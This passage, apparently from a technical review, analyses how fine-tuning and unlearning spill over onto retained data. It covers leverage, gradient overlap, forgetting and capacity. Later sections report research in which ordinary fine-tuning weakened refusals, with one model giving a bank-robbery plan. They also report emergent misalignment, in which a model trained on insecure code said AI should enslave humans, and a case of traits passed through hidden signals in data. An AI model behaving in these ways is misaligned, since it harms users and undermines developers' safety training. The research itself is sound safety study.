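Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the squares of the entries in column $j$ add up to $P_{jj}$, which is typically about $p/n$. These entries are the changes in the $n$ fitted outputs when target $j$ rises by 1. Their mean square is therefore about $p/n^2$, and their root mean square is about $\sqrt{p}/n$. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, raising one example's target by 1 moves its own output by about 0.01 and the others typically by about 0.003. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 0.001 and 0.0003.

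The other outputs barely move, but the new example's output also moves only 1% of the way to its target. The ratio of the other outputs' typical movement to the new example's is $(\sqrt{p}/n)/(p/n) = 1/\sqrt{p}$, which is about 0.32 for 10 parameters and does not depend on $n$. Giving the example more weight moves the parameters further along the same line, so the ratio stays the same. If the developer adds enough weight to move the new example's output by nearly the full 1, the others typically move by about 0.32.

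Adding parameters lowers this ratio, as long as examples still far outnumber parameters. With 1,000 parameters, it is about 0.03. A model with more independent directions usually has one that fits the new target and overlaps less with the rest of the data.

### Retained data inside and outside the objective

None of the three arguments applies when the model trains only on the optimised data. In the linear example from the previous section, training only on $x = (1, 0)$ until the output on it had risen by 1 raised the output on $(0.6, 0.8)$ by 0.6. That figure depends only on the two inputs, so a million more retained examples would not change it, although they would make the estimate of the average damage more precise.

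The result changes when retained examples enter the fit. Add $N$ copies of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $N$ copies of $(0, 1)$, all with a target change of 0, to the single example $x$ with its target change of 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes in the two weights, training now minimises

$$\tfrac12 (a-1)^2 + \tfrac N2\left[(0.6a + 0.8b)^2 + b^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = -0.29a$, so the output on $(0.6, 0.8)$ changes by $0.37a$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero then gives $a = 1/(1 + 0.22N)$.

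| Copies of each retained example | Change on (1, 0) | Change on (0.6, 0.8) | Change on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the fit | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.016 | −0.013 |

The retained data change the direction of the update and limit how much the model learns on $x$. Lowering the second weight cancels part of the spillover onto $(0.6, 0.8)$, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.37 for each unit learned on $x$, but adds some spillover onto $(0, 1)$. One copy of each retained example is enough to achieve this ratio, and further copies only reduce learning on $x$. With 100 copies of each, the output on $(0.6, 0.8)$ moves by just 0.016, mainly because the output on $x$ moves by only 0.044. If the developer gives $x$ enough weight to learn it fully, the spillover rises back to 0.37 for any $N$.

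We can also use this case to check the formula that Zhao and colleagues derived. With ten copies and no penalty, the jointly trained model's error on $x$ is 0.31 − 1 = −0.69. The formula's factor between $x$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.167, so removing $x$ should change the output at $(0.6, 0.8)$ by 0.167 × (−0.69) = −0.11, which exactly cancels the 0.11 in the table.

A spare weight can remove the conflict. Suppose the model has a third weight that only $x$ uses, so the inputs become $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Joint training can then raise the third weight by 1 and leave the other two unchanged. The model learns $x$ completely with no spillover onto the retained examples, however many there are.

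Training on $x$ alone doesn't find this solution. Plain gradient descent raises the first and third weights by 0.5 each, because both affect the output on $x$ equally, and the output on $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ rises by 0.3. The spare weight halves the damage, but the gradient reflects which weight is free to change only when the objective includes the retained data. Similarly, McCloskey and Cohen's network kept its first list only when training mixed the two lists.

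Ordinary fine-tuning resembles training on $x$ alone. Pretraining on a large dataset may have given the model features that reduce spillover, but the fine-tuning objective no longer includes that data, so no gradient from it opposes further changes to the weights. Replay restores this gradient by mixing retained examples into fine-tuning.

### Measured gradients are aligned

At a joint minimum without a penalty, the balance condition makes the two average gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the cosine of the angle between them should be −1. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, measured this cosine for forget and retain sets in trained models and found it was positive in every setting. It was small when the forget set was one whole class of images. It was close to 1 when the forget set was a random 10% of the images, and also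 on TOFU, a benchmark where language models must forget facts about fictitious authors.

These models were therefore not at an unpenalised joint minimum. One likely reason is weight decay, which Cai and colleagues applied to their image classifiers at a strength of 0.0005. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and $n$ examples in total, the balance condition becomes

$$n_f\, g_f + n_r\, g_r = -n \lambda \theta$$

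With a weight penalty, the gradients of the losses on the two sets can point the same way, because larger weights would reduce both losses and only the penalty keeps the weights from growing. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, since both losses could still fall.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) analyses a simple model in which the forget and retained gradients can align perfectly. The model classifies examples using one weight per feature, with a loss of $e^{-w}$ on each example whose label the feature predicts correctly. Suppose a feature that predicts labels correctly appears in 10 of 100 forget examples and 90 of 900 retained ones, and the weight penalty has strength 0.1. Training on all the data settles where $0.1w = 0.1e^{-w}$, which gives $w = 0.567$. At this weight, the average forget loss and the average retained loss have the same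 gradient, −0.0567.

Retraining without the forget set leaves the weight at 0.567, because the feature is just as common in the remaining data. But a widely used type of unlearning method lowers the average retained loss while raising the average forget loss. In this example the two terms cancel, leaving only the penalty, which drives the weight to zero. The model loses a feature it needs for the retained data. Although the retained set is nine times larger than the forget set, it does not dilute the effect, because the objective gives the two averages equal weight, with opposite signs.

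If the gradients on the optimised and retained data are aligned, a small unlearning step raises the loss on both, while a small fine-tuning step lowers it on both. Suppose a small unlearning step on a random 10% forget set raises the average forget loss by 0.1. Under the balance argument, the average retained loss would fall by 0.1/9, or about 0.011. If the two gradients are equal, as one would roughly expect for a random forget set, the retained loss rises by 0.1 instead. The measurements don't show whether fine-tuning gradients are aligned in this way, since fine-tuning data are usually new to the model and rarely a random sample of what it has already learned.

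The positive cosines mean that the simple balance formula cannot be used to predict the first step of unlearning in these models. They are still consistent with the cruder limit on total loss, which compares the beginning and end of joint training and does not constrain the gradients at the end.

Cai and colleagues also showed that a first-order guarantee can fail over many steps. They raised the forget loss using only steps at nearly right angles to the average retained gradient, estimated from each batch. To first order, such steps should leave the average retained loss almost unchanged. But when the forget set was random, accuracy on retained images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, fell to 0.84%, about the same as guessing. With accompanying steps to lower the retained loss, accuracy was 99.78%. When the forget set was a whole class, the forgetting steps alone left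 retained accuracy at 93.49%. Curvature and errors in the batch estimates can both cause steps that look harmless to add up to serious damage.

### More parameters than examples

The leverage argument gives no useful figure once a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. The average leverage can't exceed 1, so $p/n$ overstates it when $p > n$. If the inputs are all linearly independent, the model fits every target exactly and $P$ is the identity matrix. Changing one target by 1 then moves that example's output by 1 and leaves the other fitted outputs unchanged. Many different parameter settings fit the targets exactly, and they can give very different outputs on examples outside the fit.

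Fine-tuning usually involves fewer examples than parameters. The safety training by Lu and colleagues described in the previous section used 21,000 examples, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical language model. A weight penalty makes leverage meaningful again by replacing the parameter count $p$ with an effective number of parameters. Each direction in parameter space adds a fraction to this number, close to 1 if the data constrain that direction much more strongly than the penalty does and close to 0 if the penalty dominates. For a large network, the effective number therefore depends on the curvature in very many directions.

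Cai and colleagues removed a random 10% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 and retrained a ResNet-18, which has roughly 11 million parameters, from scratch on the rest. The network classified 99.98% of the remaining images correctly but only 77.7% of the removed ones. Its accuracy on test images was similar, at 76.7%, as expected, because randomly removed images are statistically like new data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between accuracy on removed images and accuracy on test images. For 5,000 removed images, the chance that the two accuracies differ by more than 2 percentage points is less than 4%.

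Accuracy on the remaining images was almost perfect because the network was large enough to fit nearly all of them, regardless of which other images were in the training set. Removing an image mostly affected accuracy on that image. Leverage near 1 would produce this pattern, although accuracy alone can't show how far the underlying probabilities moved.

### When a small average hides large changes

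All three arguments concern totals, averages or shared parameter movement, and none of them implies that the harm is evenly spread. Suppose the average loss on 9,900 retained examples rises by 0.001, for a total of 9.9. The loss could have risen slightly on every example, or it could have risen by 0.1 on each of 99 examples, or by 9.9 on a single one, and stayed the same on the rest.

In a least-squares fit to 1,000 examples, suppose two examples use only a feature that the other 998 don't use. If both have the same value for that feature, each has a leverage of 0.5, so raising the target of one by 1 raises the fitted outputs on both by 0.5 and changes no other output. The average movement over the other 999 examples is only about 0.0005, but one of them moves by 0.5, about a thousand times the average.

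Rare facts closely related to others in the training data could behave like this pair. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (2026) warns that unlearning can unintentionally affect retained samples closely related to the forget set, especially when they share features from pretraining or have similar meanings. Adding unrelated examples to the retain set would improve average performance on it without helping those samples.

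Keeping every retained example's loss unchanged is a stricter requirement than keeping their average loss unchanged. To first order, the update must be perpendicular to each example's gradient, and so to every combination of those gradients. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their method on this condition in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*. The condition becomes harder to satisfy as the retained set grows more varied, because each new independent gradient removes one more direction in which the model can change.

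## When spillover is large: shared directions, related data and safety behaviour

Fine-tuning usually leaves out the retained data. In that case, spillover depends on how strongly the parameter changes needed for the optimised examples also affect everything else. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on this effect in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*.

### A lower bound on spillover

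Take a model with one output and $m$ optimised examples. Each example has an output gradient, and gradient descent on a linear model can move the parameters only along combinations of these $m$ gradients. Awasthi and colleagues call the set of all such combinations the fine-tuning tangent space, written $T$ here. Any move of length 1 within $T$ changes the outputs on the retained data by some typical amount. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ is the smallest of these amounts:

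$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T,\; \|v\| = 1} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\!\left[(\nabla f(x') \cdot v)^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{x'}$ is the average over retained inputs. The overlap is zero if $T$ contains even one direction that changes no retained output.

For a linear model, the proof is short. Let $e$ be the list of the $m$ errors and $J$ the matrix whose rows are the output gradients on the optimised examples. To remove the errors, the parameter change $\Delta$ must satisfy $J\Delta = -e$. Multiplying by $J$ can lengthen a vector by at most a factor $\sigma$, the largest singular value of $J$, so $\Delta$ must have a length of at least $\|e\|/\sigma$. Gradient descent keeps $\Delta$ inside $T$, where each unit of length changes the retained outputs by at least $\gamma$. If $S$ is half the mean squared change in the retained outputs, then

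$$S \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, \gamma^2\, \frac{\|e\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

In the earlier two-weight case, the optimised example is $(1, 0)$ with an error of −1, and the retained examples are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. The only direction in $T$ is $(1, 0)$. A unit move along it changes the retained outputs by 0.6 and 0, so $\gamma^2$ is the average of 0.36 and 0, or 0.18. Since $\sigma$ is 1, the bound is 0.09, which equals the spillover from training.

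Adding optimised examples usually makes the bound looser. Suppose we add a second one, $(0, -1)$, that the model already fits. Training still changes only the first weight, so the spillover is still 0.09. But $T$ now covers the whole plane, including the direction $(0.95, -0.32)$, which changes the two retained outputs by only 0.32 and −0.32. This lowers $\gamma^2$ to 0.1 and the bound to 0.05. The bound uses the direction in $T$ that changes the retained outputs least, even if training doesn't move that way, and a larger $T$ usually contains a direction that changes them less.

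Awasthi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear models, up to a constant factor, under several conditions:

- The loss is the squared error, and gradient descent with small steps runs until the model fits the optimised examples.
- The optimised examples have far fewer outputs in total than the model has parameters, and their gradients are linearly independent.
- The initial errors are small enough that the parameters move only a little and the output gradients hardly change.

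The linear argument could fail because, as the parameters move, the gradients rotate and carry the path slightly outside $T$, and the outputs stop changing in exact proportion to the movement. Both effects grow with the square of the errors, while the main movement grows in proportion to them, so both effects are negligible when the errors are small. Many theorists use this small-movement regime, called lazy training, to show that training works well, but here it also guarantees a side effect, because parameters that stay near the start also stay close to $T$.

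### Many independent directions dilute the effect

Unavoidable spillover may still be tiny. Awasthi and colleagues calculate the lower bound on spillover for a linear model with normally distributed inputs. If the optimised and retained inputs both vary equally in all $d$ dimensions and the $m$ errors each have size 1, the bound is of order $m/d$, which is small when $d$ is much larger than $m$.

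A direct calculation gives the same answer. If the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1 and $m$ is much smaller than $d$, the optimised inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so correcting all $m$ outputs requires a parameter change with a squared length of about $m$. A random retained input has a mean squared component of $1/d$ along any given direction, so the mean squared change in its output is about $m/d$.

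With 8 corrections in 80 dimensions, the mean squared change in retained outputs is 0.1, so a typical output moves by about 0.32. With 8 corrections in 8,000 dimensions, it moves by about 0.03. For a single correction in $d$ dimensions, the typical movement is $1/\sqrt d$, which is also the typical overlap between random gradients.

In this theory, spillover is large when the optimised and retained data share a small number of directions. The data can use far fewer directions than the model has parameters. If all inputs, optimised and retained, lie in the same 6 dimensions of a billion-dimensional space, a one-unit correction moves a typical retained output by about $1/\sqrt6$, or 0.41.

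### Overlap, distance and small movements

Awasthi and colleagues tested this on a linear model and on a small network with one attention layer. Each input was a sequence of five vectors of dimension $d = 80$. The inputs came from two populations, A and B, each lying near its own 6-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. After pretraining each model on 5,000 examples from both populations, they fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with altered targets and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

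With 32 fine-tuning examples, the linear model's spillover, averaged over 40 trials, rose from about 0.003 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.156 when they were identical. In the attention model it rose from 0.006 to 0.149, and the computed tangent-space overlap rose too. The attention model fitted both populations well when fine-tuned on examples from both, so the changes on B did not arise because B was hard to learn.

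A second experiment tested whether spillover is larger on inputs closer to the fine-tuning data. The researchers gave both populations the same centre but spread B more and more widely, which put its inputs further from those in A. Spillover grew with distance. This refutes the simplest version of the nearness idea, but the result is almost guaranteed for the linear model, because inputs in a wider population are longer and fine-tuning changes a linear model's output in proportion to the input's length.

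Penalising parameter movement made the parameters move less, but spillover was still large when overlap was high. In a linear model, such a penalty leaves $\Delta$ inside $T$, so it can reduce spillover mainly by reducing how much the model learns.

These experiments used tiny models and trained them with Adam, whereas the theorem covers plain gradient descent. The measured overlap was also noisy because it depends on the single least harmful direction. The results therefore support the general mechanism more than the exact bound.

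### One fact, many capitals

Related facts may share directions. In one unlearning experiment, training a language model to make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" also made "Rome" less likely after "The capital of Italy is". The effect on "Rome" was about 75% as strong.

Many different changes to a model would make "Paris" less likely in that sentence. The model could lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the tendency to put a noun after "is". Gradient descent changes each contributing parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so it does some of each. The last two changes also affect sentences about Italy.

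The pattern of damage suggests that the model mostly lost some of its ability to use the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence, and rather little that was specific to France. The effect was somewhat stronger for countries closer to France, with exceptions. It was very weak in languages with other alphabets, and the false sentence "The capital of Italy is Paris" did not become less likely.

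### Why forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity

Even if shared directions cause spillover, the most similar tasks do not necessarily interfere most, since training again on the same task does no harm. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that similarity between tasks could either reduce or increase forgetting in image classifiers. When a network first learned to tell two kinds of object apart, a second task with objects caused less forgetting than one with animals. But when the first task included two kinds of animal and two kinds of object, a second task with objects harmed the object classes more than the animal classes.

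Their explanation was that forgetting is worst when the two tasks are moderately similar, as measured by the network's internal representations. Training on objects alone doesn't teach a network to represent animals differently, so it represents any second task in a fairly similar way to the first, and the less similar task causes more forgetting. A network trained on both has learned to separate them, so further training on objects causes less forgetting of animals.

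A linear model shows why there is a peak. Suppose its weights start at zero and it learns to output 1 on first one input, then a second, both of length 1. Let $c$ be the inner product of the two inputs. After the first task, the output on the second input is $c$, which is too low by $1-c$. Correcting this changes the output on the first input by $c(1-c)$.

| Similarity $c$ | Shortfall on the second task | Change on the first task |
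|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1 | 0 |

Training on a second task causes little forgetting if the task is identical to the first, because there is nothing to correct, or if it is unrelated, because the correction doesn't affect anything the two tasks share. Ramasesh and colleagues derived the same pattern for a network that trains only its last layer. They confirmed it by blending the images and labels of a first task with those of a dissimilar second task, and found that intermediate blends caused the most forgetting. Adding an "other" category of assorted images to the first task reduced forgetting and made the network more likely to represent new material differently.

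In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) then separated two kinds of similarity. They trained a two-layer "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another, which let them control how similar the teachers were in their features (the first-layer weights) and in how they combined those features. Forgetting again peaked at intermediate feature similarity, but the two kinds of similarity interacted in complicated ways.

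The peak is not universal. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, analysed a linear model whose second task uses the inputs of the first, rotated at random within a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions. With far more parameters than directions in the data, the average forgetting on the worst-case data, after scaling, is

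$$\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^2$$

This is the square of the last column in the table, with $c = 1-\alpha$. It peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions rotate. But when the data use as many directions as there are parameters, forgetting is $2\alpha$, which is highest for the least similar tasks. The second task then determines every parameter, so nothing specific to the first task can survive unless the tasks agree.

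Goldfarb and colleagues saw a similar change in networks that recognise handwritten characters. They made the second task less similar by shuffling the pixels in an increasingly large central square of each image, up to the full 28 by 28. In a network 400 units wide, forgetting peaked when the square was about 16 to 24 pixels across. In much narrower networks, fully shuffled images caused about as much forgetting as partly shuffled ones.

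Two 2026 studies found that forgetting rose steadily, with no peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), it rose with the number of classes in a later task that did not overlap with the first. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes a second task that changes gradually from a copy of the first to its exact reverse. As the task changed, forgetting rose and the gradients of the two tasks became increasingly opposed.

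The resistor result fits the linear model once we distinguish two kinds of dissimilar task. An unrelated task uses different directions from the first, while a reversed task uses the same directions but requires the opposite output. If the second input in the table is the same as the first but its target is −1, the output on the first task moves by 2, eight times the peak in the table. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a simple model of a network's internal features. Features that the new task does not use receive no gradient, and features it uses in the same way survive. The worst damage is to features that both tasks use but that count towards opposite answers. A single measure of similarity therefore conflates how much two tasks overlap with whether the shared features count towards the same answers.

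### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning often weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which developers want to keep. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass on popular datasets of ordinary instructions, and one of the models on questions about images. They then used GPT-4 to rate the models' answers to harmful requests.

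| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse. More passes through the data did not always do so.

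Safety training also seems easier to lose than other training. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a safety task and an ability task in both orders, with equal amounts of data. In all nine pairs of tasks, performance on the first task dropped more when it was the safety task. The average drop was about 18 percentage points for safety and 4 for ability. These safety tasks involved recognising toxic statements, avoiding social bias and responding gracefully to criticism, so the result may not fully apply to refusals. The size of the drop also ranged from less than 1 point to 47.

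A model may stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them from harmless ones, or because it still does but answers anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested which of these happened in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using each original model's internal activity. They then applied each probe, unchanged, to that model's fine-tuned versions.

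Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. At the last token of the request, the probe still worked almost perfectly in all of them, including one that obeyed 92% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last of the fixed template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, where a chat model computes the first token of its answer. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread, fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

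Some change at the last template token is expected, because fine-tuning trains the model to predict the first token of every answer from that position. As a control, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to tell long requests from short ones. This probe also lost some accuracy there, but its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely. The harmfulness result is still a correlation, because a probe can show that a model's activity contains information without showing how the model uses it.

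Shared directions could explain why training on harmless requests weakens refusals. Harmless and harmful requests end with the same template tokens, so part of the activity that leads into the answer is the same for both. Training that makes a helpful opening more likely after thousands of harmless requests would then make it more likely after harmful ones too. The effect also depends on the training data, which fits this explanation. Alpaca, which contains varied everyday instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on it from the seven models in the main experiment. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not, though the mathematics problems did in one model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a plan for robbing a bank after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of mathematics. Everyday instructions probably have more in common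 with requests for harmful instructions than school mathematics does, although Cao and colleagues did not measure how much the gradients overlap.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples, chosen either at random or because their gradients conflicted strongly or weakly with safety training. All three choices did comparable damage, and some models went from almost never answering harmful requests to answering up to 86% of them. The paper therefore argues against the earlier explanation that a small number of unusual harmless examples with conflicting gradients cause the damage.

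This is good evidence that unusual examples are not needed, but much weaker evidence against shared directions in general. If nearly all harmless examples make a helpful opening more likely, they push the model in roughly the same harmful direction, so choosing among them makes little difference.

Guo and colleagues instead propose that safety training routes a model's existing recognition of harm to a refusal through a few directions in the last layers. They found that signs of refusal still built up inside the fine-tuned model, but signs of compliance built up more. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining. Both findings are consistent with the probe results.

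They also found that the curvature associated with refusals rose 11-fold in part of the last layer after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions, and they treat this as a cause of the fragility. But they estimated curvature from the squared gradients of the log probability of a refusal, which are close to zero when a refusal is almost certain and grow as it becomes less likely. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused at least part of the rise.

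### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model to behave badly on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans when asked for its thoughts on AI. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

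To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on three control datasets: secure code, answers that comply with harmful requests, and the same insecure code with prompts that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching purposes. None produced similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because only the request had changed. The researchers suggest that the misalignment depends on the intent the training examples imply.

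The broad misalignment seen after training on insecure code differs from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment.

Misalignment also depended on the format of the test prompt. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model told to be evil, in which numbers such as 666 were common. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Models trained on insecure code were likewise more misaligned when asked to answer in the form of Python code. Both results fit the idea that spillover depends on how much a test prompt has in common with the training data.

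The visible content of the data can't fully explain the spillover. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment with number sequences written by a misaligned GPT-4.1. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with known negative associations, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned.

Broad changes of this kind are not always malicious. Awasthi and colleagues cite a 2025 result known as weird generalization, in which fine-tuning a model to use archaic names for birds made it adopt a 19th-century persona, even on questions unrelated to birds.

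### Shared directions and persona features

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that tangent-space overlap may explain emergent misalignment and weird generalization. The leading alternative explanation is that a model learns internal features for kinds of character, or personas, from human writing. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens a feature for a malicious character, which then influences the model's answers on every subject.

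Studies have found direct evidence for such features. In their review of later work, Betley and colleagues describe a study in which a "toxic persona" feature became stronger after training on insecure code and was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers reduced misaligned answers by removing a direction they had found in a model's internal activity. Unlike the overlap results, these findings come from large language models and include interventions as well as correlations.

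The persona account also explains why the answers become malicious and not merely worse, and why the same code does no such harm when the user has asked for it. The theorem can't explain the first, because it defines spillover as a mean squared change in outputs, which gives a minimum size for the change but no direction. It can't predict the second without a measurement of the gradients.

The two ideas are compatible, however. Training on code could share directions with questions about philosophy or marriage through a persona feature that influences answers on many subjects. On this view, the change spreads because the directions overlap, and the feature accounts for its content. Few directions may be needed, since other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest such addition to a weight matrix.

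In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues ran the closest test of overlap in language models. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on insecure code, risky financial advice and other narrow datasets, and recorded the models' internal activity on training and test prompts before and after. The more the activity on the two sets of prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed it. This relationship disappeared when they replaced the real directions with random ones. Activity before fine-tuning also predicted how aligned the answers to particular prompts would be afterwards, explaining 22% to 52% of the variation.

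These results fit the idea of shared directions, but the study looked at one layer at a time and measured only activity, not the error signals that also determine how much gradients overlap.

No one has yet tested the theorem on a large language model, and Awasthi and colleagues say that confirming their explanation there needs a more detailed study. The theorem's conditions also fit language models poorly, because these models train on a different loss and the theorem requires far fewer outputs than parameters. If the 6,000 insecure-code answers averaged 100 tokens and the vocabulary had 100,000 entries, there would be 60 billion outputs to fit. That is more than the 32 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment. With so many outputs, $T$ could include directions that hardly affect the retained data, and the guaranteed minimum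 would be close to zero even if the actual spillover were large. In such models, it would be more useful to measure an average over the directions that training actually takes.

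## What determines how much is forgotten over a whole training run

Gradient overlap explains how one training step can damage other abilities, but the total damage over thousands of steps can vary widely. Among widely used models, the share of test questions forgotten during one stage of training ranges from about 1% to almost 30%.

### How much popular models lose

Harmon and colleagues measured these losses by comparing models before and after nearly 30 stages of training. They counted losses and gains question by question and corrected both for lucky guesses. The table shows the overall results for some models of similar size.

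| Model | Stage of training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | More pretraining, on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | More pretraining, on mathematics | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Reasoning, from a pretrained model | 8.7% | 14.3% |
| s1.1 7B | Reasoning, on a small dataset | 7.7% | 9.1% |
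| OpenThinker3 7B | Reasoning, on a large mixed dataset | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Reasoning, on a large code dataset | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenMath2 8B | Reasoning, on a large mathematics dataset | 28.8% | 4.2% |

In most stages, models forgot the answers to 5% to 13% of the questions, and in many stages they gained more correct answers than that. Forgetting was greatest after training on large datasets about a single subject. The same correction for guessing gives an upper limit on forgetting, because a model can't forget what it never learned. That limit was 54.5% for both Llama models in the table, so Llama 3.1 Instruct lost about a fifth of what its starting model had learned, and OpenMath2 lost more than half.

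Some of this loss is a failure to answer in the right form. Nemotron Code Reasoning sometimes replied with a number instead of the letter of an option, or put its answer inside a program. Harmon and colleagues had another language model extract the answers, which shrank some extreme results but left the overall trends unchanged. The category results also need careful interpretation, because "Culture", which showed some of the largest losses, contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

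The distance a model's weights move poorly predicts how much it forgets. The change that turned Qwen2.5 7B into its Coder version was 87% as long as the original weight vector, and the model lost 7.6%. OpenThinker3's weights moved by just over 20% and it lost 8.4%, while the first OpenThinker's weights moved by 1.8% and it lost 12.6%. These models differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits the earlier theory, in which the direction of a change matters as well as its length.

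Larger models forget somewhat less. During instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost about 17% of what it had learned, and the 32-billion-parameter version lost about 9%. A larger model may have more room for new material.

### Nearly full models

A language model can store only a limited amount of information, typically 2 to 4 bits per parameter according to work cited in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could store 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers trained such a model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. Training on only 7 to 20 tokens per parameter uses a fixed computing budget most efficiently, but developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may train on as many as 60,000.

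A language model near its capacity is like the earlier linear model without its spare weight, because changing its weights in almost any direction affects something it has already learned.

Ordinary fine-tuning can't show whether a model has run out of capacity, because it may overwrite old material even when there is plenty left. Marek and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on text like the pretraining data, which the old model can generate itself. This penalty favours using spare capacity, if there is any, over overwriting old material.

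When fine-tuned on Spanish, a 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English, however strong the penalty was. In a wider set of runs, every model reached a target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, but with severe forgetting. When the penalty was strong, models that were small or had been pretrained for a long time still hadn't reached the target after 100 passes through the data.

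Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but the penalty reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did. Limited capacity sets a minimum on forgetting, and fine-tuning without retained data usually causes much more forgetting than that.

Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and loss, without measuring the stored information directly. It is still unclear how close today's much larger models are to being full.

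### Catastrophic overtraining

In 2025, Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining, which normally gives a better model, can give a worse one after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from different points in pretraining. Later checkpoints were better before fine-tuning but could be worse afterwards on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. The researchers called this catastrophic overtraining and suggested that models become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues.

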